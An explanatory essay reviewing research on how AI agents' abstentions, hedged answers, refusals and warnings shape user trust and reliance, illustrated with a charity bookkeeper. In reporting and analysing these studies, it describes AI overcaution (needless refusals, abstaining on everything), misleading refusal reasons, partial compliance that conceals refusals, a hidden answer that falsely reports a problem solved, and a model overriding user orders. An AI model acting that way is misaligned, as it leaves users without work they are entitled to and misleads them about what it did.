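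Comparing a selective agent with one that refuses equally often at random could distinguish between them, but with 18 questions the difference would be small. Even if all four refusals replaced false answers, only 9 of the remaining 14 answers would be true, or 64% instead of 50%. A better design might use 40 questions, half of which the agent would get wrong, and 16 refusals. An agent that refused only questions it would get wrong would then give 20 right answers out of 24 (83%), compared with about 12 (50%) if it refused at random.

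Participants would need to learn after each question whether the answer was right, or they could hardly tell which agent they had. They should also earn money for correct final answers and pay a little for each check, so that the experiment measures reliance as well as opinion. A third group would see the selective agent's 24 answers without the 16 refused questions. If people who saw the selective agent's refusals came to check less than this third group, they must have learned something from the refusals. If both groups checked equally little, and less than the group with random refusals, they would have learned only from the accuracy of the answers.

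In an earlier study, the system did abstain on the hard cases. *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) had 108 people decide whether short phrases came from descriptions of a laptop or a jacket, with help from a simulated system. Its suggestions were right for the 20 clear phrases. For the ten ambiguous ones, it gave one group the right label, another the wrong label, and the third no label. Participants rated the abstaining system about as competent and trustworthy as the one that was always right.

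Papenmeier and colleagues take this as a sign that a system can abstain without losing credibility. But the system that was wrong about every ambiguous phrase got equally good ratings, so without feedback, participants apparently couldn't tell a good system from a bad one. With about 36 people per group, the study could also have missed a modest loss of credibility. Its evidence about behaviour is stronger. On the ambiguous phrases, people chose the correct label 76% of the time with right suggestions, 69% with none and 42% with wrong ones. Over half of those given wrong suggestions said the suggestions had not influenced them.

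### How people decide when the agent abstains

When an agent abstains, the user has to decide, so their combined accuracy depends partly on the user. In the worked example, the selective agent answers 75 of 100 questions correctly and leaves 15 to the bookkeeper. If she gets 60% of those 15 right, the total is 84 correct answers. Engineers often estimate such totals by combining an agent's answers with decisions that people made without an agent. The estimate is sound only if people who are told that an agent has abstained decide as they would have alone.

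Bondi and colleagues tested this assumption with photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. An AI model sorted the photographs into those with animals and those without, and deferred to a human on about 1% of them. It chose these well, since its predictions were correct for 97.8% of the photographs it kept but only 57.7% of those it deferred. The researchers then showed 198 people 80 of the deferred photographs, picked so that the model was right about half of them. Each photograph came with a message that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, both, or neither.

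People did best when they learned only that the model had deferred. They were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% when they saw neither message. The model had deferred on all 80 photographs, so the message didn't pick out the harder ones. Participants did not know this. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder, but the study did not record how long people took.

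Showing the prediction lowered accuracy overall. When the model was wrong, people who saw its prediction alone were right 41.9% of the time, 8.7 points less than those who saw neither message. When the model was right, seeing its prediction raised accuracy by only 5.1 points. People already tended to agree with the model on photographs it classified correctly, so its prediction had less room to help. An agent that abstains and then adds its best guess may therefore undo the benefit of abstaining. This may not hold for an agent whose uncertain guesses are usually better than the user's own, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that the exact pattern would carry over to other tasks.

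Each photograph required only one decision, but many jobs require several, and an agent may abstain on some of them while answering the rest. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this with 259 clinicians, using the records of patients admitted with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. The clinicians first judged three cases without AI. In the next six, one group saw the AI's predictions for all three conditions. For the other group, the system withheld the wrong predictions and a few right ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

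These are the results for the conditions on which the system would abstain.

| | No AI | All predictions shown | System abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level. But clinicians still failed to treat patients who needed treatment about as often as when they saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues plausibly suggest that some clinicians took a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, even though everyone in the group had first confirmed that the disease could be present or absent in such cases. Another possibility is that clinicians thought more readily of the diseases for which they did see predictions.

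Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by only 2 points among those who had. This might mean that people learn to read abstentions correctly. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference statistically. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may also explain some of the increase. Users can still misread an agent's abstention. If the bookkeeper's agent reports on a donor's name and address but abstains on the amount, she may assume that the amount is fine.

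### Hedged answers

An agent can also answer and admit that it is unsure. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that opened with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that opened with "I am certain it's". Whether responding to these phrases helps users depends on how well the phrases match the system's accuracy.

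In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right about four of them. In two groups, half of the engine's answers began with a hedge. The researchers assigned the hedges at random so that they would not indicate which answers were wrong. One group read first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", and the other read impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but".

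| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |

First-person hedges made people agree with the system less often and answer more accurately, mostly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which were not statistically significant. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, by 0.34 points on a five-point scale, but did not significantly change how trustworthy they thought it was. People without AI did better than any group with it, which is unsurprising because the system was wrong half the time.

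These hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong. They helped because they made people doubt the system, which is usually a good idea when it is right only half the time. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised users' accuracy by about 8 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 or 4 points when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same for a more accurate system, random hedges would stop helping once it was right about 70% of the time. At 90%, they would lower users' accuracy by 2 or 3 points. The break-even point is rough because the estimates come from an exploratory analysis. Hedges from a good agent are therefore worth including only if they fall mainly on its weak answers.

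In Kim and colleagues' study, hedging some answers may also have affected how much people trusted the others. Participants who saw first-person hedges rejected the AI's unhedged wrong answers 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. The researchers did not test this difference, and it did not appear with impersonal hedges. If it is real, admissions of doubt made people warier of the system's other answers. If users had taken the hedges as a sign that the system could tell when it might be wrong, they would have trusted its unhedged answers more.

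### Why training may reward guessing

To train a language model, developers commonly have people compare or rate responses, train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), reward models score confident, fluent answers higher than hedged ones because the people who supply the ratings often prefer them.

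Nahar and colleagues point out that the preferences they found could produce this effect. Let *T*, *F* and *R* be the average satisfaction with a true answer, a false answer and a refusal. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected rating is *pT* + (1 − *p*)*F* for answering and *R* for refusing. Participants preferred even false answers to refusals, so *F* is greater than *R*, and answering scores better whatever *p* is. A model trained purely on such ratings should therefore never refuse, even when it is certain to be wrong.

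The incentive is also strong. Together, their estimates put false answers about 1.6 points above refusals and true answers about 2.3 points above them. For refusing to score better whenever *p* is below the bookkeeper's 87%, a false answer would need an additional penalty of about 17 points. The scale runs only from 1 to 5, so modest corrections to the ratings would not be enough.

Ordinary tests create a weaker version of the same incentive. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students who guess on a hard exam. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, while a guess with no chance has the same score. They argue that adding more tests for false statements will not solve the problem while the main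 benchmarks still reward guessing, so they want the scoring of those benchmarks changed.

Evidence that preference training has this effect is less direct. Nahar and colleagues did not train a model, and their participants could not check the answers. Paid raters with clear instructions and time to look things up might penalise false answers more heavily. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites a 2026 finding that confident errors increased over the training stages of Tulu 3, an open model. That fits the argument, but Tulu 3's training included more than preference data, so the increase could have other causes. The paper also cites work in which later training made a model's confidence more useful in some cases and less useful in others.

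Developers can also reward abstention directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on questions with checkable answers and rewarded them for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) instead changes the preferences, always ranking an abstention above an attempt when the documents supplied with a legal question can't support an answer. This keeps raters' preference for definite answers from affecting the comparison in those cases, where it does harm.

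*I-CALM* (2026) uses a prompt that offers the model 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If *p* is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering scores 2*p* − 1 on average, which exceeds 0.4 only when *p* is above 70%. If abstaining scored 0, the threshold would be 50%.

Too much encouragement to abstain can make models refuse questions they should answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites a 2026 study in which models that could abstain during reinforcement learning sometimes learned to abstain on everything. Nahar and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark result in which Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large model from 2024, had the lowest rate of false statements on the questions it attempted but refused 57% of the questions it should have answered.

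## Refusing on grounds of rules, ethics or the user's own interest

Unlike an abstention, a policy refusal is poor evidence of what an agent can do. The charity's agent would have declined to search for donors' addresses even if it could have found every one, so the bookkeeper learns from the refusal only about the aims the agent's makers gave it.

### Ability, goodwill and predictability

A refusal can change a user's trust in three things. *Ability* is whether the agent can do the job. *Goodwill* is whether its makers built it to serve the user's interests. *Predictability* is whether the user can tell in advance what it will do. The address refusal shouldn't change the bookkeeper's trust in the agent's ability. It may lower her trust in its goodwill, because the donors' interests came before hers. The agent becomes more predictable to her if she now understands the rule, and less predictable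 if the refusal surprised her and she can't tell what else the rule covers. If she came to think the agent more predictable but less on her side, the two changes could cancel out in a single trust score.

The reason an agent gives for refusing affects which beliefs about the agent a user revises. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 language models and classified the responses. Among the responses that did not comply, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's rules and 1% claimed inability. An ethical reason implies that the request was wrong, and perhaps that the person who made it was too. Citing the rules shifts responsibility to the company that wrote them. If the agent claims inability, the user will probably think it less capable, which is a mistake if it refused because of a rule.

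Users may find it hard to tell whether an agent is unable or unwilling to do a task. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), researchers asked models to repeat Wikipedia text on social issues. GPT-4.1 in particular often refused, citing technical limits on text length. The researchers treated such explanations as refusal language learned in training, and found some of them dubious. A user who believes them may conclude that the agent can't handle long documents and stop giving it any.

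### How people rate refusals

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest controlled experiment on styles of policy refusal. In it, 480 people in the United States each rated eight chatbot responses. Every question came with a motive for the participant to adopt. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might play a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or someone looking for jokes to use against particular groups.

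Each participant asked each of four chatbots one question with a benign motive and one with a malicious motive. For some participants, the chatbots fully answered the benign question and refused the malicious one. For others, they did the reverse. The refusals took four forms: a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection (a refusal with an offer of related information) and what Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, which gives vague, general information without any sign that the chatbot is refusing. These are the average ratings on seven-point scales, calculated from the published regression results.

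| Response | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Willingness to use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 5.49 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 3.30 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 3.24 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 2.51 |

Partial compliance lowered every positive rating less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Satisfaction, for example, fell by 1.41 points instead of 3.45. The participant's motive made almost no difference. The best predictor of the ratings was how well the response matched the participant's expectations, but participants rated that match in the same survey, and someone pleased with a response would probably also say it matched their expectations.

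Zheng and colleagues also conclude that refusals annoyed people with malicious motives more than people with benign ones, but their design can't support this. They adjusted for whether the chatbot had treated the motive correctly, which is fully determined by the motive and whether the chatbot refused, so the three effects can't be separated. Adding up their coefficients gives the average satisfaction for each group. After a flat refusal, people with benign motives were about 0.7 points less satisfied than people with malicious ones, the opposite of what the paper concludes. After partial compliance, the two groups were equally satisfied. We would expect this pattern if people mind a refusal more when they have done nothing to deserve it.

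The experiment's questions included "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", and only the participant knew of any bad motive. A chatbot that flatly refuses to discuss a balanced diet seems broken, so the low ratings may reflect puzzlement as much as resentment. The results are better evidence about needless refusals than about refusals of plainly harmful requests.

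Participants also saw each kind of refusal only once, in a single exchange with a prepared response. The experiment therefore can't show whether explanations lose their effect with repetition, as they seemed to in Nahar and colleagues' study. Participants also couldn't argue, rephrase or come back the next day. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) argues for studying refusals in mental health support as experiences that develop over an interaction. Most importantly for reliance, the survey had no question about trust, and participants never had to decide whether to check a later answer.

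*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller experiment, compared ways of denying requests that a model was unable or not permitted to fulfil. According to Li and colleagues, participants found brief denials more frustrating than informative or redirecting ones, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. The results of both experiments support saying more than "no", but longer denials usually contain more useful content, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the manner of refusing.

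*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two models and vote for the better response. Ordinary responses won 36% of their comparisons, refusals for technical reasons, such as lacking live data, won 16%, and refusals for ethical reasons won 8%. Ethical refusals won 4% of their comparisons against ordinary responses. The disadvantage of refusing was smaller when the prompt was clearly sensitive and when the refusal was more detailed and closer to the prompt's subject.

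Pasch suggests that people accept technical limits but feel judged by ethical refusals. The figures are consistent with this but can't prove it, because the two kinds of refusal are responses to different prompts. Someone who asks for today's gold price may know that neither model can give it, while someone who asks for an offensive joke can often see that the other model wrote one. The votes also measure only which response users preferred, not whether they would trust the refusing model with their next question.

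### What people do after a refusal

Ratings don't measure whether refusals change what people do. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied this using logs of real conversations. Because language models' responses vary partly by chance, the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev compared such conversations to estimate how much a refusal changes the chance that the user sends another message.

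The data allowed precise estimates for 13 combinations of a model and a pool of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. Simple comparisons exaggerated the effect for several models, because people who send risky prompts are less likely to continue whatever the response. For one model, Koala-13b, a raw gap of 21 points shrank to 3 after adjustment and was no longer statistically significant.

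Users may keep writing after a refusal because they want to get past it, not because they trust the agent. In the one pool where refusals seemed to make people more likely to continue, though not significantly, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. Other users may leave because they accept the refusal and have nothing more to ask. The logs also come from older models on websites that attract enthusiasts and testers, and the analysis doesn't separate refusals by reason.

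Kireyev's method depends on models refusing a request in some conversations and answering it in others. This inconsistency makes them less predictable, because a refusal doesn't show that the model is following a firm rule. Suppose the charity's agent refuses the address search 70% of the time and each attempt is independent. A user who tries three times then has a 66% chance of getting an answer. She may well conclude that refusals are obstacles to get around, and she would have no reason to rely on the agent to protect her own address from someone equally persistent.

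### Partial answers, hidden and open

Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance to combine safety with a good experience. They also describe it as creating "an illusion of compliance". If the charity's agent responded to the request for an address search this way, it might explain that charities often find donors' details through public registers or past correspondence, and that the best method varies by country. It would not mention that it had decided not to search.

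Participants noticed that something was missing from the partial answers. They rated partial compliance 1.34 points less compliant than a full answer, compared with 4.18 points less for a flat refusal. But they rated partial compliance about as transparent as a refusal with an explanation (4.41 against 4.25). The survey asked how transparent the response seemed in its decisions about what to disclose. The explained refusals gave a reason for those decisions, while the partial answers were designed to disclose nothing about them. Perceived transparency is therefore a poor guide to whether users know what an agent has withheld.

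Hidden refusals are a serious drawback for reliance because the user can't tell which answers are complete, so even those are less useful to her. Suppose the agent trims 20 of the bookkeeper's 100 answers without saying so, and that, as with the donor records, a check takes 2 minutes and an unnoticed gap loses her 15. Each answer then has an 80% chance of being complete. This is below her threshold of 87%, so she should check all 100, which takes 200 minutes. If the agent marked the 20 trimmed answers, she would know where the gaps were without checking.

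Some deployed models already refuse in this way. *Longitudinal Monitoring* asked models for encyclopedia text and found that non-explicit refusals, which imply some compliance but don't do what the user asked, were increasingly common in newer models such as GPT-5. Li and colleagues used harmful prompts and found the opposite pattern, with 90% of refusals explicit and only 4% of all responses complying in part. Models may refuse openly when a request is clearly unacceptable and leave things out of their answers when it is borderline, but neither paper tested this.

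The term "partial compliance" also has different meanings. Li and colleagues use it for responses that deliver a recognisable part of what the user requested. They have a separate category for refusals that provide substantial help of another kind, which made up 39% of refusals. They connect these refusals with *safe completion*, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025 as an alternative to outright refusal. As Li and colleagues describe it, the model should address the user's underlying need without supplying harmful details. Another measure, which can overlap with the substantial-help category, counts refusals that merely offer to help with something else (55%).

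A safe completion can be open or hidden. In the open version, the charity's agent would say that it won't look up addresses for donors who left none, then draft an email inviting them to supply one. The bookkeeper would have a useful draft and know which step remained undone. In the hidden version, the agent would produce the same email but report that the address problem was solved.

None of the responses that Zheng and colleagues tested both admitted the refusal and gave the user information. Their partial answers gave some information but concealed the refusal, while their redirections admitted the refusal but typically only offered to provide information. Participants may have preferred the partial answers because they were more useful, because they avoided an explicit refusal, or both. Pasch's data suggest that usefulness explains much of the preference. Responses that raised an ethical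 concern but still attempted the task won 38% of their comparisons, slightly more than ordinary responses did. The data included only 1,235 such responses, and many presumably gave users most of what they wanted, but the result is evidence that people tolerate an open reservation if it comes with help.

Zheng and colleagues also found that reward models often ranked partial compliance last, which the researchers regard as a mismatch with what users want. The low ranking may also protect users. Training that rewarded partial compliance that users aren't told about would probably make them more satisfied, but it would also make it harder for them to know what they had received.

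### Does refusing to do harm earn trust?

Research on how people judge one another gives some reason to expect that refusals can raise trust. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of Trustworthiness from Intuitive Moral Judgments*, studied reactions to people who had answered moral dilemmas, such as whether to kill one innocent person to save five. Across five studies, participants thought people who refused because certain acts are wrong whatever the benefits (a deontological judgement) were more moral and trustworthy than people who accepted the killing because it led to the best outcome (a consequentialist one). They also preferred those who refused as social partners and trusted them more in economic games. Bostyn and Roets confirmed the main finding in 2017, according to FORRT's entry on the paper in an atlas of replications.

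In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, a conversation between Crockett and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Kahneman offers predictability as an explanation, since someone who breaks rules whenever the consequences favour it might do so in dealing with you. Crockett adds that we can't see inside other people's heads, so we infer how they will treat us from their judgements. By this reasoning, an agent that won't compile the donors' addresses for the bookkeeper is also less likely to compile hers for someone else.

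But the participants in these studies were observers, who lost nothing when the person they judged refused to harm a third party. An agent that refuses the bookkeeper's request protects the donors but leaves her without the addresses. Pizarro's explanation, in a release on Newswise, is that people like such rules because they emphasise respect for others' wishes. The refusal respects the donors' wishes and overrides the bookkeeper's, so on his account the donors should trust the agent more, but it is unclear whether the bookkeeper should.

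An agent that refuses a request to protect strangers also weighs their interests against its user's. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes rejecting harm as a means to an end from impartial concern for everyone's good. People might admire an agent that rejects harm as a means to an end and still want an assistant that is partial to them.

The available evidence gives little support for a carry-over to users. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, even participants playing a malicious role rated a flat refusal about 1.7 points less ethically appropriate than full compliance, and an explained refusal about 1 point less (again adding up the published coefficients). If people gave an agent moral credit for refusing to help them do harm, it should have shown up in these ratings. But this evidence is limited, because the survey question asked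 participants to take helpfulness into account, they were only pretending to be malicious, and refusing to explain a balanced diet prevents little harm. The smaller penalty that Pasch found for sensitive prompts suggests that people are more forgiving when a refusal has an obvious purpose, but not that they trust the agent more because of it.

Experiments with robots are relevant because the robot resists the person giving the order. In a 2014 study, Briggs and Scheutz had people order a small robot to knock down towers of cans, including one it had just built. When the robot protested and showed distress, some people let it leave that tower standing. Jackson and Williams (2019) found that when a robot responds to an improper command with a clarifying question, the question can misrepresent what the robot is willing to do and weaken people's sense that the act is wrong. If the charity's agent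 asked the bookkeeper which donors' addresses she wanted before it refused, she could reasonably have thought the search was permitted. Both studies show that a robot's objection, or the lack of one, can influence the person giving orders, but not that people become better at judging when to rely on the robot.

In a direct test, one person would make a harmful request while another watched, and each would then decide whether to entrust the agent with their own private information. If only the observer trusted the agent more after a refusal, the effect would not extend to users. The person making the request would have to really want it fulfilled, which is hard to arrange ethically.

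A refusal can also follow a rule without showing good judgement. Li and colleagues cite 2026 work by Pattison and colleagues on "blind refusal", in which models declined to help people evade rules whether the rules were just, unjust or absurd. Such an agent is predictable, but users can't learn much from its refusals about whether it would protect them.

### Refusing for the user's own good

Guide dogs learn to disobey unsafe commands, which trainers call *intelligent disobedience*. If a blind handler tells a well-trained dog to cross when a car is coming, the dog stays where it is. This refusal should increase trust. Dog and handler both want a safe crossing, and the dog has seen something she could not. It only stops, so she can listen for traffic and decide what to do next. Often she will hear the car pass and know that the dog was right.

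An agent's refusal seldom meets all of these conditions. If the charity's agent declines to send 600 letters late at night because the bookkeeper's recent messages contain many typing errors, it is guessing that she is tired and that she would rather wait. She may never find out whether waiting helped. Even a well-meant refusal might make her trust the agent less, because she had not agreed to let it judge whether she was fit to work.

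In more serious cases, how an agent refuses may matter as much as whether it refuses. Li and colleagues found that models were most likely to express concern when a request involved suicide or self-harm, yet about 40% of those refusals described the request or its intention as wrong. Clinical guidance recommends being non-judgemental towards people in distress, and Li and colleagues worry that moral criticism could add to the shame such people often already feel. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, also found that chatbot refusals tend to begin by apologising and then moralise. Neither study measured how users reacted, so it is only a plausible guess that these refusals reduce trust in the agent's goodwill.

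### When disobedience serves the user

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives a mathematical account of when it is good for a person that a robot, meaning any autonomous system, disobeys her. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident.

In their model, a person gives an order at each step and the robot chooses whether to follow it. Both aim to get her what she wants, but only she knows what that is. Each possible action has a list of features φ, and its value to her is θ·φ, the sum of the features weighted by how much she cares about each. The robot has to estimate the weights θ from her orders, which are imperfect evidence because people sometimes ask for the wrong thing. The probability that she orders an action is proportional to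 *e*^(*Q*/β), where *Q* is the action's value to her and β measures how erratic she is. When β is close to zero, she nearly always orders the best action, and when it is very large, she orders almost at random.

Suppose the bookkeeper has two templates for thank-you letters, worth 10 and 8 points to her, and β is 2. She orders the better one with probability *e*^5/(*e*^5 + *e*^4), or 73%. An obedient agent therefore uses the worse one 27% of the time and loses 2 points each time, an average of 0.54 points per order. An agent with a correct model of her preferences would always use the better template and avoid this loss. Milli and colleagues call this gain the *autonomy advantage*.

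A robot can do better than the person's orders only if it sometimes disobeys. A robot that makes the best use of its evidence provably never does worse on average than an obedient one, provided its model of the person is right. It does equally well only if it ends up following every order, and full obedience is the best policy only for a person who always orders the best action. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. It can improve more on an erratic person's orders, but it takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders reveal less about it.

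The proof no longer applies if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the second template thanks the charity's volunteers by name, which is worth 3 points to the bookkeeper and brings the template's true value to 11. She now orders it 62% of the time, so following her orders yields an average of 10.62. If an agent's model leaves out the volunteers and still ranks the first template higher, the agent uses that template every time and yields 10. It overrides her orders to serve her interests, but she gets an average of 0.62 points less per order.

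Milli and colleagues found the same problem in simulations. Robots whose models were missing features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than those that always obeyed. The researchers conclude that designers should aim for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but for now should make them err towards obedience and give them models with too many features rather than too few.

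They also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. One kind of robot picks the weights that make the person's orders most probable. Given only one order, it will follow that order if any set of weights would make the order the best choice. Designers can therefore have the robot obey for a while, ten orders in the simulation, and check whether it would have followed each order if that order were its only evidence. If it would have rejected many of them, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. Robots whose models lacked features did better with this test than without it, and robots with complete models did no worse.

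The model measures only the value of what the robot does. It leaves out the person's trust and any harm from her being unable to predict the robot. In practice, she might switch off a robot that overrode her more and more often, even if each decision was correct. To her, a robot that has learned her preferences can look just like one whose own model is incomplete, because both do something other than what she ordered.

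The guide dog avoids much of this problem by stopping instead of choosing another route. Milli and colleagues' robot does something other than what it was ordered to do, so the person may not learn that it disagreed until she sees the result. If the charity's agent declined to use the second template and gave its reason, the bookkeeper could tell it about the volunteers. She would lose a minute on the first batch of letters, and the agent could use the right template from then on.

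## Interruptions as warnings: false alarms, misses and what silence means

An agent that stops before a risky action is warning its user. The user has to decide what to do when a warning comes and what to assume when none does. Researchers have studied both decisions for decades, using alarms like those in cockpits and control rooms.

### Hits, misses and the threshold

Suppose the charity's agent gives each planned action a risk score and interrupts the bookkeeper when the score exceeds a threshold. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of alarms, sorts the outcomes into four kinds. An interruption is a *hit* if the action was dangerous and a *false alarm* if it was safe. Silence is a *miss* if the action was dangerous and a *correct rejection* if it was safe.

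Some safe actions look risky and some dangerous ones look harmless, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits, but also some correct rejections into false alarms. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, measures how well the scores separate the two kinds of action. If the scores of safe and dangerous actions follow two bell curves of equal width, *d′* is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. Designers can set the threshold wherever they like, but they need a better detector to raise *d′*.

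### Why most warnings may be false

Suppose 100 of the agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous, and it flags 90% of those and 5% of the safe ones. It then interrupts for 90 dangerous actions and 495 safe ones, so only 90 of its 585 interruptions, or about 15%, are warranted. Of the 9,415 actions it doesn't flag, 10 are dangerous, or about 0.1%, compared with 1% of all its actions.

The *positive predictive value* is the share of warnings that are warranted, and the *negative predictive value* is the share of silences that are right. Both depend on the detector and on the *base rate*, which is how common danger is. The second and third rows of the table change only the base rate. The last two change only the threshold, keeping *d′* at the 2.93 implied by the first row.

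| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Dangerous actions flagged | Safe actions flagged | Interruptions | Warranted | Danger when silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 5% | 585 | 15% | 1 in 940 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 5% | 1,350 | 67% | 1 in 87 |
| 10 | 90% | 5% | 509 | 2% | 1 in 9,500 |
| 100 | 73% | 1% | 172 | 42% | 1 in 360 |
| 100 | 98% | 19% | 1,979 | 5% | 1 in 4,000 |

If developers make the bookkeeper's agent safer, so that it plans 10 dangerous actions instead of 100, but leave the detector alone, the share of interruptions that are warranted falls from 15% to 2%. For the original agent, a stricter threshold raises the share to 42%, but lets 27 dangerous actions through instead of 10. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) points out that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings. At the extreme,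 an agent that requests approval for every action misses nothing, but only 1% of its prompts are warranted, which is the base rate.

### Heeding alerts and relying on silence

First in 2001 and again in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Joachim Meyer distinguished between acting on a warning system's alerts and assuming that all is well when it gives none. Alarm researchers call these *compliance* and *reliance*, but "reliance" has a broader meaning elsewhere, so *heeding alerts* and *relying on silence* are clearer.

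In principle, people should heed alerts according to how often alerts are correct (the positive predictive value) and rely on silence according to how often silence means nothing is wrong (the negative predictive value). False alarms should then make people less likely to heed alerts without affecting their reliance on silence, which only misses should reduce. If the agent queries hundreds of harmless deletions but never lets a harmful one through, the bookkeeper has reason to doubt its queries but no reason to inspect the work it does without asking.

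*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this prediction on 32 students, who tracked a drifting target with a joystick while monitoring a hard-to-read gauge. They pressed a key whenever the gauge failed by leaving its safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 half-minute trials. One group had no aid, and a second had an aid that announced every failure and gave no false alarms. The third group's aid announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, while the fourth group's gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. Participants knew which kind of error to expect.

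Misses made participants rely less on the aid's silence but no less on its alerts. Participants whose aid missed failures responded to its alerts as fast as those with the perfect aid (0.37 and 0.41 seconds), but they tracked the target less well, presumably because they kept watching the gauge.

False alarms harmed both responses. Participants whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to its correct alerts, while the group with no aid took 0.91 seconds to respond to the same failures. Their tracking error before any alert or failure averaged 243, compared with 182 for the group with misses, a difference that was not statistically significant, and between 98 and 131 for the other two groups. They also detected failures less accurately than people with no aid. Yet their aid never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until the aid alerted them.

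Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, and so come to see the whole aid as error-prone. Frequent alerts might also be distracting in themselves. Participants may also have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alert, which would make sense because an alert came in 72 of the 80 trials and 44% of the alerts were false. The researchers doubt this explanation because the group's decisions were slower, but those decisions might have been even slower if participants hadn't looked early. The group's poorer tracking may therefore not show that they distrusted the aid when it was silent.

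Other evidence on this crossover is mixed. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked the eyes of pilots flying simulated drones. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew the pilots' attention from their other tasks to the system gauges, but the study had little statistical power.

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) found no clear crossover in four experiments with 256 people, though they cite other studies that found one. They did not design their experiments to detect a crossover. They varied how often problems occurred, which changed both predictive values at once.

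Meta-analyses support the simpler claim that people adjust their responses to alerts and to silence according to how often each is correct. *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors* (2022) combined 68 data points from eight sources and found that people adjusted their reliance on silence more than their compliance with alerts. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) estimated slopes of 0.74 for alerts and 0.89 for silence. The slope for alerts means that when the share of warranted alerts rises by 10 percentage points, the share people act on without checking rises by about 7 points. Neither result shows whether false alarms also reduce reliance on silence.

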